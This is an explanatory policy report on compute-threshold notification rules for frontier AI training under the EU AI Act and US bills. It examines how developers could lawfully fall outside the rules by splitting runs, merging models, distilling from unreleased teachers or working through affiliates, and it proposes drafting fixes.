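# How AI developers could avoid having to notify regulators before training a frontier model

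## What notification rules require and what triggers them

A pre-training notification duty is a legal duty to tell a public authority about a very large AI training run before the run starts or before it ends. It gives officials time to examine the project, and perhaps stop it, before the model is finished. The usual trigger is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first such threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with their own thresholds.

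Very few laws that contain a figure such as 10^26 require developers to announce their training plans. Most use the figure to identify the models whose developers must publish safety documents at release, which is a different duty with a much later deadline.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

A large language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP count measures the amount of work, not its speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled.

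Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model gains general knowledge from a large and varied body of data. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes it on narrower data and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the better attempts. Throughout, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from which training can resume after a hardware fault, months later, or in another building. A training run is one continuous job of updating parameters, but checkpoints blur its boundaries. Pausing a run for a week involves the same computation as ending it and starting a new one from its last checkpoint, so a law has to define where one run ends and the next begins.

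For language models of the standard design, a rule of thumb gives the compute of pretraining from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Roughly two of the six operations come from running a token forward through the model (one multiplication and one addition for each parameter). The other four come from working backwards to find how each parameter should change. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

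6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws, so the EU's rules cover the run but the American laws don't. Both inputs are design choices that a developer normally settles, at least roughly, before committing a cluster of chips to the run, so it can make a usable estimate of the compute before training starts.

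The rule of thumb covers only pretraining. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later post-training. The EU AI Act also counts other activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the developer in the example uses a further 8 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer's legal obligations stay the same. The same addition would push a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP over the European threshold, if the rule counts reinforcement learning.

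### Why the timing of notice matters

An authority can halt only the training it knows about, and large runs do not take very long. Suppose the model in the example is trained on 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of 8 × 10^18. The run then takes about 52 days and passes 10^25 FLOP around day 15. If the developer had to notify the authority only after crossing that threshold, and took two weeks to do so, the notice would arrive around day 29, with more than half the training finished. Officials would still have to read it, ask questions and reach a decision, and the training might well be complete before they did.

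A finished model is harder to control than an unfinished one. Its parameters are a file that someone can copy, steal or publish, and the developer can use the model internally before releasing it. In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An order like that stops people from using a model but doesn't undo the training, and it comes after the developer has spent the money and has the most reason to fight it.

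Compute suits an early trigger because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can know before training, while capability tests require a model that already exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists two advantages of compute as a measure: it can be known in advance, and officials can verify it after training.

The same article acknowledges that training compute does not track every risk and becomes a less reliable measure as algorithms improve. Research it cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, compute would in effect double four times, and a run just under 10^25 FLOP could match one that had taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The article recommends treating the threshold as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny, and continuing to update it.

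Early notice also has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. The developer must disclose plans that may change and that its competitors would like to see, and the authority receives a forecast when it might prefer a model it could test.

### Which rules require notice before or during training

Among the American and European measures now in force, only the EU AI Act can require developers to notify a regulator before training a frontier model. Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model belongs to this class once its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must then notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known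 that it will be met". That text includes the amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, which kept the two-week deadline.

The phrase "becomes known" makes this a pre-training duty, or at least allows it to be one. A developer that has settled on 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens can calculate the training compute before the run begins, although how early it legally "knows" the result is open to argument.

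Several features of the European duty limit what it achieves. It applies to providers that place a model on the EU market. A provider that notifies the Commission may argue that its model does not present systemic risks despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. Article 52 contains no waiting period, so a provider can continue training immediately after sending its notice. The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified, but it has to become aware of the model first. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce them with fines.

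Executive Order 14110 came closer to true advance notice. It directed the US Commerce Department to require companies to report ongoing and planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations, so a company could have to report a training run before it began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nothing at the federal level has replaced it, and CNA reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026.

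The state laws set a compute threshold for frontier models but don't require developers to notify regulators before training one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from June 2026. All three require developers to publish a transparency report before or at deployment and to report serious safety incidents. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep filings on their ownership and business up to date with a state agency, but these filings don't cover planned training runs. Illinois' bill was still awaiting signature that June, but all three states had enacted their laws by 22 October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

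The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the federal bill that comes closest to a notification duty, but it doesn't require notice before a training run. Under the text introduced in July, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, but no particular run, and the company renews it once a year or when ownership or other details change. Other provisions might incidentally reveal a run. Large developers send a summary of the risks from internal use of their models about every three months, and the very largest must retain independent verifiers who report at least twice a year. None of these requirements is triggered by an upcoming run. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026),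 the sponsors' own account of the bill, also lists no requirement to give notice before a run.

The omission is odd because the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore halt a training run but might not hear about it. The EU does roughly the reverse, requiring developers to give notice but not to pause after giving it.

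Other American proposals sit further from the training stage:

- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require transparency reports before or at deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it leaves out even the company filings of New York and Illinois.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would oblige companies to maintain the means to shut their systems down and to report incidents within 15 days. It reaches a company only once it earns at least $500 million a year from the technology, by which time the training is long over.
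- Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of the development of new models.
- Anthropic has circulated a private draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes testing, public reports on new models and incident reports, with a federal judge deciding whether to halt a model. Neither that account nor CNA's mentions notice before training.

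Stronger bills also focus on release. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers whose systems cross a compute threshold to undergo government testing before the models reach the market, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

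The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced around the start of December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rank it among the strongest bills so far, along with the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft. They say its licensing regime would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, developers are under more pressure than the voluntary wording of Executive Order 14409 suggests, though that pressure still applies to release rather than training.

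The table is current as of early December 2026, except that its entry for the FRONTIER Act describes the July text, which Representative Trahan has since revised.

| Measure | Status | Trigger | Earliest information due to officials or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | In force | Cumulative compute above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of its becoming known that the model will meet it |
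| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports on ongoing and planned training |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Public report by the time of deployment |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Company filing; public report by the time of deployment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Company filing; public report by the time of deployment |
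| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Company registration; public report by the time of deployment |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Public report by the time of deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Compute worth over $100 million, plus company revenue | Incident report within 15 days |
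| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Result on a classified test of cyber capabilities | Voluntary access before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Very large models, plus company revenue or spending | Public report on new models |

Of the measures in the table, one now in force can require notice before training ends, and another did until it was revoked. The pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain.

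### The four parts of a trigger

Whether a notification rule covers a project depends on more than the size of its threshold. Each rule must also specify what it measures, which training runs count, when it applies, and which developers and places it covers. A developer can avoid the duty to notify by falling outside any one of these conditions, even if it clearly meets the other three.

Notification rules usually count arithmetic operations, and the count can cover only the final pretraining run or everything that improved the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead measure computing power by its cost at US market prices for cloud computing. As chips get cheaper, a fixed sum such as $100 million pays for more operations, so the threshold becomes looser each year unless officials revise it. Executive Order 14409 uses a test of capability, which may be closer to what officials care about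 but can be applied only once there is a model to test.

Whether a developer crosses a compute threshold also depends on which training runs are counted. Two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each fall below the European threshold separately but exceed it together. An aggregation rule combines several runs, stages or companies before comparing the total with the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would add to the original training run any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Aggregation is harder when one company builds on another's model, because lawmakers must decide whose earlier compute counts toward the second company's total. The EU has a special rule for modified models.

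The duty to notify can arise when a developer decides to train, when the run starts, when it crosses the threshold, when training ends or when the model is released. Most of the American measures above use release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it "has trained, or initiated the training of" a large enough model. The definition therefore applies from the start of a run, but the report on the model is not due until deployment. Counting compute broadly does little to give regulators advance notice if the deadline is that late.

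Last, a notification rule applies only to developers within its jurisdiction, and sometimes only to those above a certain size. The fact that brings an activity under a country's law is called a connecting factor. In the EU, it is placing the model on the Union market, wherever the model was trained, and a company established outside the EU can be a provider. The FRONTIER Act would cover entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", but would require registration only from developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A new company with no sales could therefore use borrowed money to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without having to register.

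### Avoidance and concealment

Avoidance means arranging the work so that the duty to notify does not apply, while concealment means hiding work to which it does apply. Suppose a developer's draft plan comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer cuts the training data by a fifth to bring the total down to 8.8 × 10^24, and sends no notice to the Commission, it has avoided the duty. Every company document can record the decision accurately, and the reason may simply be cost. If the developer instead carries out the original plan, offers the model in the EU, and enters 8.8 × 10^24 in its technical documentation, it has concealed the work. The recorded figure is false, and the developer has broken the law.

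The two cases need different remedies. Only a change in the rule would cover the developer that cut its data, because even better inspection would find no violation. The developer with the false figure was already breaking the rule, so better drafting would do little to stop it.

A developer can also miss a required notice without hiding anything. For example, it might mistakenly believe that only pretraining counts and leave synthetic data generation out of its total. The EU measures cumulative compute, so the developer should have given notice if the omitted compute would have brought the total over 10^25 FLOP. Even if a developer does keep a model below the threshold, the Commission may still designate it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, though usually after the model has been trained.

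## Splitting one training effort into several smaller runs

Suppose a law requires developers to notify regulators of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold applies to each run separately. A developer planning to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could split the work into four runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each run is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to notify regulators, even though the four runs together exceed it by 20%.

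Splitting the training helps the developer only if the four runs contribute to one strong model. Four separate models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each aren't equivalent to one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, so the developer has to combine them. It could run the jobs in sequence, each starting from the last checkpoint, which is continued pretraining of one set of parameters. It could also train several branches in parallel and merge them, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or spread the work over several companies.

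A law's accounting rules determine how much of the combined compute it counts. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in this accounting create loopholes, and propose seven principles for standards that would leave less room for gaming. Two European documents go into more detail. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) set out a counting method in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain in Annex A.1 what providers should count. Neither document binds providers. The JRC study is outside advice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

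### Merging branches trained separately

Merging turns several trained models into one by doing arithmetic on their parameters. A developer trains a base model, copies its checkpoint, and trains each copy further on different data, such as code for one and scientific papers for another. Researchers call these models experts. The simplest merge averages each parameter across the experts. A variant called task arithmetic subtracts the base model's parameters from each expert's, scales the differences, and adds them back to the base. Either calculation takes very little compute compared with the training.

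The experts need to start from a common base model. When two models start from different random parameters, a given parameter plays unrelated roles in the two, and averaging them generally produces a useless model. So the developer can't train four models from scratch at 3 × 10^25 FLOP each and average the results. It could instead train a base with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then train four experts from it with a further 1.5 × 10^25 each. The total is still 1.2 × 10^26, and no single run exceeds 6 × 10^25. Even if a rule counted the base's compute toward each expert, each expert's total would be only 7.5 × 10^25.

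*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idea of what merging achieves. The study measures cross-entropy, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, and finds a regular pattern as the number of experts, k, increases. In simplified form:

cross-entropy ≈ floor + (tail ÷ k)

Adding experts shrinks the tail but doesn't lower the floor, which depends on the size of the base model. Going from one expert to four removes three quarters of the tail, while going from four to eight removes only another eighth of the original. A developer that splits its work this way is therefore limited by the largest base model it can train below the threshold. The study presents merging as an alternative to fine-tuning one model on many tasks. Fine-tuning usually takes much less compute than pretraining, so the pattern may not hold for experts that each take 1.5 × 10^25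 FLOP.

Both European documents would count all the compute in this plan. Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add the unique compute of every expert, which gives 6 × 10^25 + 4 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Annex A.1 includes the compute used for all the parameters in the merged model.

However, a correct total can still come too late. Before the merge, the developer has four models, each trained with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Merging them adds almost no compute but creates a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the duty to notify arises when a model crosses the threshold, officials will learn of this one too late to halt its training. The EU's alternative trigger, when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold, works better, provided the developer decides on the merge before training the experts.

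Adding up the experts' compute also risks over-counting. Erben and colleagues point out that merging adds compute faster than it adds capability, so a merged model with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is probably weaker than a model from a single run of that size. They note that some providers routinely merge parallel branches, and they worry that thresholds will steer developers away from promising techniques that use a lot of compute. They still recommend adding each expert's unique compute. That seems the right choice for a notification duty, because under-counting means the regulator gets no notice, while over-counting produces a notice about a less capable model than the figure suggests. In the EU, the developer can say so in the notice.

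Erben and colleagues are more lenient towards mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing component sends each token to a few of several sub-networks. Developers can build such a model out of existing ones. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each in this way, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, at 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26. They reason that the combined model mostly draws on abilities the component models already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule for "hiding" FLOP behind one large model, but they had seen no evidence that this would become common, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if it does.

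This leaves a large gap. Ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as 9 × 10^24, plus any joint training that followed, so a developer could put 9 × 10^25 FLOP into one product and remain below the European threshold. The study's rule for models that handle several kinds of data is stricter. If a developer trains separate text and image components and then fuses them, that rule counts the compute of both. A developer whose design falls between the two cases could argue for the more lenient rule. Annex A.1 avoids the problem by counting the compute behind any existing weights that the developer integrates, which brings the total for the ten models to 9 × 10^25.

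An ensemble keeps its models separate and selects or combines their answers. Erben and colleagues would not add together the members' compute, because no parameters change. They also think an ensemble is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members has them.

One experiment seems to count against that view, but it doesn't show that a group of small models can match one above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Harned describes it in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick. Researchers linked six openly available models so that they could build on each other's answers, and the group outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test that closely tracks which chatbots people prefer. GPT-4o was probably below the threshold too, since Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against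 Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above it at the end of 2024.

### Training a student on an unreleased teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The outputs may be finished text, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information. A student can often reach a given standard with less training than it would need on ordinary data, because it benefits from the training the teacher received. A rule that counts only the student's own training leaves out the teacher's training, which contributed to the student's performance.

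Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer could use distillation to avoid a compute threshold. It could distil from an existing model below the threshold to get a student as capable as a larger model that would have crossed it. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, which they call "Incognito", never release it, and sell only a student that falls below. They say the second route depends heavily on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they check for models that developers haven't released externally.

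Whether the developer must report the teacher model also depends on what triggers the duty. If the duty applies to the training run, as it did under Executive Order 14110, the developer has to report the teacher regardless of how it plans to use it. If the duty applies only to models on the market, as in the EU, the developer may owe no notice for a teacher it keeps to itself. Harned makes this point about the AI Act and adds that the plan may still fail because the Act can classify a model by its capabilities as well as its compute, though by then the developer has trained both models.

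Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar kinds of reuse could reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about 10. They cite Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. In reinforcement learning, an agent that learned from expert agents needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch.

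These figures don't all measure the same thing. TinyBERT's is a ratio of sizes, Orca's compares a student with its teacher without showing that the two are equally good, and the reinforcement learning result counts steps. The paper's most direct evidence compares distilled and ordinary language models at equal performance. The best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings, and a tenfold saving looks high for language models.

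The savings also leave out the cost of the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that if a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the size of the student. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining is better. A developer that built a teacher purely to keep one student under a threshold would therefore get a weaker model for its money. But a developer that uses the teacher for its own work, or sells a range of small models, has paid for the teacher anyway. It may have sound commercial reasons to release only the students, and a regulator would struggle to prove any other motive.

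Neither European document counts the teacher's training towards the student's total. Annex A.1 lists it among the items that providers need not include, and Erben and colleagues count only the computation a frozen teacher uses to produce its outputs (inference). That can still be large, because running a token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it.

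If the teacher processes every token that the student trains on, its inference takes more compute than the student's training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. For example, a teacher with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The teacher's inference on those tokens adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but far below the American threshold of 10^26. If the teacher processes only one token in a hundred, its inference adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the student stays below both thresholds.

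Pistillo and Villalobos propose two corrections. One would cover a student model whenever its teacher model exceeded the threshold, whether or not the developer released the teacher. The other would lower the threshold for reused models to reflect the compute saved, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and from 10^25 to 10^24 in the EU.

The teacher rule addresses the unreleased model directly, but it applies to students of any size. It would cover a hobbyist who trains a tiny model on text from a commercial chatbot and probably can't find out how much compute went into the chatbot. Limiting the rule to teachers trained by the same developer or its affiliates would avoid this problem.

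The lower threshold would also catch some student models whose teachers were below the normal threshold, although the lower threshold relies on the doubtful factor of 10. Pistillo and Villalobos think regulators could cope with the extra cases because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. They concede that the number could grow quickly because distillation takes few resources. For example, a team of six built Orca, a distilled model.

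### Dividing the work among affiliates and partners

Companies can also split the work among themselves. A parent company might train the base model, while three subsidiaries train experts and a fourth merges them. Within a corporate group this need not reduce the model's capability, because the same engineers can run the same jobs on the same chips and share checkpoints freely. Independent partners are at a disadvantage because they have to trust each other with valuable parameters and agree on a common base before any of them starts.

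What a rule counts here depends on whether it adds up compute by model or by company. A rule that counts by model reaches the same total however many companies took part. If each company reports only the compute it used itself, four subsidiaries can each truthfully report 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would add to a model's total the later modifications that its developer makes, which leaves room for argument when a sister company makes them. (Renting chips from several cloud providers makes the work harder to observe, but doesn't change the legal total.)

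The European Commission's guidelines count all development after the large pretraining run as part of the same model if the provider does the work or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. This clearly covers a subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions. Another company that modifies the model on its own account becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to the Commission's FAQ.

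Suppose a parent company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a sister company adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.15 × 10^25. If the sister company acted on the parent's behalf, the parent's model has crossed the threshold and the parent must notify the Commission. If the sister company acted independently, it doesn't become a provider, because it used only 28% of the original compute. Unless the law expressly adds affiliates' compute together, the outcome depends on who controlled the work, and the companies themselves write the contracts that will serve as evidence of control.

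### How the JRC study counts compute

By default, Erben and colleagues count any computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it updates those parameters itself or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

They illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. The search changed no parameters, so counting only the compute used for parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the total. The search still counts because the program generated games suited to its own level of play at the time, which would have been much less useful for training a different model. By the same reasoning, a developer using reinforcement learning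 to train a language model can't reduce its total by generating the model's practice attempts in a separate job.

Erben and colleagues exclude from the count any data that a developer could reuse to train other models. They also exclude failed experiments and abandoned branches, even when engineers learned a lot from them.

The developer then estimates the total in two ways. One uses the familiar formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, adjusted for unusual designs. The other starts from the hardware:

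training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

In 23 cases the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study averages them, but its main text calls for the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and its annex for the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. If the estimates are 0.85 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10^26, so the choice of average decides whether the developer has crossed a threshold of 10^26. Either average can also fall below the threshold when one of the estimates is above it. A regulator more worried about missing a large run would use the higher estimate.

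The study's last rule spares developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total, though the authority can still ask them to count a particular technique. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether developers can leave the minor operations out of the total or just don't have to itemise them. If they can leave them out, an effort of 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP could be counted as about 0.92 × 10^26 (0.8 × 1.15 × 10^26), and the developer would not have to give notice. Any effort up to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP could fall below the threshold this way.

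Erben and colleagues chose 20% because it is about the size of the error that remains after averaging. They argue that small errors matter little when thresholds are a factor of 10 apart. This makes sense for their purpose of picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny (they would also raise the EU threshold to 10^26). It works less well for a legal duty that begins at an exact threshold. Measurement error can raise or lower an estimate, whereas leaving out minor operations always lowers it, and the developer knows in advance by how much.

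The hardware estimate partly corrects this because it includes everything that ran on the developer's own chips. If the formula gives 0.92 × 10^26 and the hardware estimate is the full 1.15 × 10^26, their geometric mean is 1.03 × 10^26 and the developer has to notify the regulator. It would be simpler to let developers leave minor operations off the itemised list but require them to include an estimate for those operations in the total.

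### What Annex A.1 counts

The European Commission starts from a wider principle than Erben and colleagues do. It says that, as a general rule, providers should account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, whether or not it updates any parameters. The table compares the two documents.

| Work that went into the model | JRC study | Annex A.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts merged on a shared base | Base once, plus each expert's unique compute | All compute behind the merged weights |
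| Existing models built into a mixture of experts | Largest model only | All compute behind the integrated weights |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Not counted | Counted unless the data is public |
| Synthetic samples that the developer throws away | Not counted | Counted if the rest of the data is not public |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted if people only learn lessons from them |
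| Allowance for imprecision | Minor operations up to 20% need no detailed tracking | Estimate may be off by 30% |

The documents differ most over synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it, because a developer can reuse the data for other models, much like text written by people, and because it's hard to say how much compute went into a given sample. One developer may generate ten answers and keep the best, while another generates a hundred and keeps one. Some datasets also draw on many models whose makers haven't disclosed their compute. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

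The European Commission follows the recital. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. This can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a model's own training uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer uses another model, with 400 billion parameters, to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best 1 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, the generation takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's total is 1.3 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Counting only the kept tokens would give 5.8 × 10^24, and the JRC study's method gives 5 × 10^24.

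Annex A.1 makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This is reasonable for data that a developer finds online, but the exception has no express limit for data that the developer published itself. A developer near the threshold could publish its synthetic dataset and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Competitors would also get the dataset, which may be enough to deter developers from doing this. Lawmakers could prevent it by limiting the exception to data that the provider and its affiliates had no part in generating.

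A provider that buys data from an affiliate or supplier may not know how much compute was used to generate it. That compute should still count, because the annex includes the generation of non-public data without saying that the provider must have generated it. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware records cover only the machines a developer controls, not a closed model that it accesses over the internet. They also argue that data from outside the company should be treated the same way as data made in-house, and they would count neither. To count both, a regulator would have to make suppliers disclose their compute.

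The 30% margin in Annex A.1 allows for uncertainty in the provider's best estimate. A provider could honestly estimate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and actually use as much as 1.24 × 10^25. The European Commission therefore expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its compute, during training and afterwards, and to notify if the total crosses it or is going to.

There is also some disagreement about whether safety work should count towards the threshold. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards that don't discourage developers from reducing risks, which could happen if every safety measure brought a model closer to the threshold. Annex A.1 partly addresses this by leaving out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), since these only diagnose problems. Erben and colleagues oppose a general exemption for safety training.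 Safety training is often difficult to separate from training that makes a model more capable, and a developer could relabel capability training as safety training to lower its total.

### Why splitting pays most just above a threshold

A developer that is slightly over a threshold has little to gain from the excess compute and can easily move it elsewhere. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and the developer had 1.15 × 10^26, it could keep 9.5 × 10^25, or more than four fifths of the total, in one run and put the remaining 2 × 10^25 into a branch or a sister company. It might instead cut its plan to just under 10^26 FLOP without splitting it, which would give up an improvement of about 2% in test loss, a measure of prediction error. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that an improvement of that size takes about 14.4% more training compute, and they consider it roughly the smallest that is statistically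 significant.

If the full effort uses ten times the threshold, each run must use less than a tenth of the compute to avoid notice, so the developer needs at least eleven runs. Merging can't make up for this, because the base still has to fit under the threshold, which fixes the floor. Doubling the number of experts from five to ten also removes only a tenth of the original tail. The developer would also waste a great deal of money. Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would cost up to $1 billion. Sending a notice is cheap by comparison, although a developer may care more about the obligations that follow it.

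Distillation is less constrained, because the teacher can be any size. A developer could train a teacher with 10^27 FLOP and sell a student whose total training compute is below 10^26 FLOP. The student's small size limits what it can learn, and Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation loses its advantage over ordinary pretraining above a certain level of compute. But the developer can still use the teacher internally. If the law requires notice only of models that reach the market, officials may never learn of the developer's most capable model.

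## Continued pretraining of existing models

A developer can build a frontier model by continuing to train a finished model, either its own or another company's. The model's training might total 3 × 10^25 FLOP over two years without any single run exceeding 10^25 FLOP.

Continued pretraining can leave a regulator uninformed in two ways. If the law restarts its compute count at each stage, a developer can keep every stage below the threshold and never have to give notice. Adding the stages together solves this problem, but if the law requires only one notice, the developer can report a fairly small model once and then multiply its compute without reporting again.

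### How an existing model takes on more compute

To resume training, a developer loads the saved parameters and feeds the model new data, usually mixed with some of the old kind so that it keeps its earlier abilities. Compute is calculated the same way as for the original run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a further 3.3 trillion tokens take about 2 × 10^24. The second run uses only a fifth of the European threshold, but it brings the model's total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

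The developer can also enlarge the model before training it further, which is called model expansion. The developer copies the trained parameters into part of a bigger network, fills the rest with new parameters (either derived from the old ones or set separately), and continues training. The bigger network learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained.

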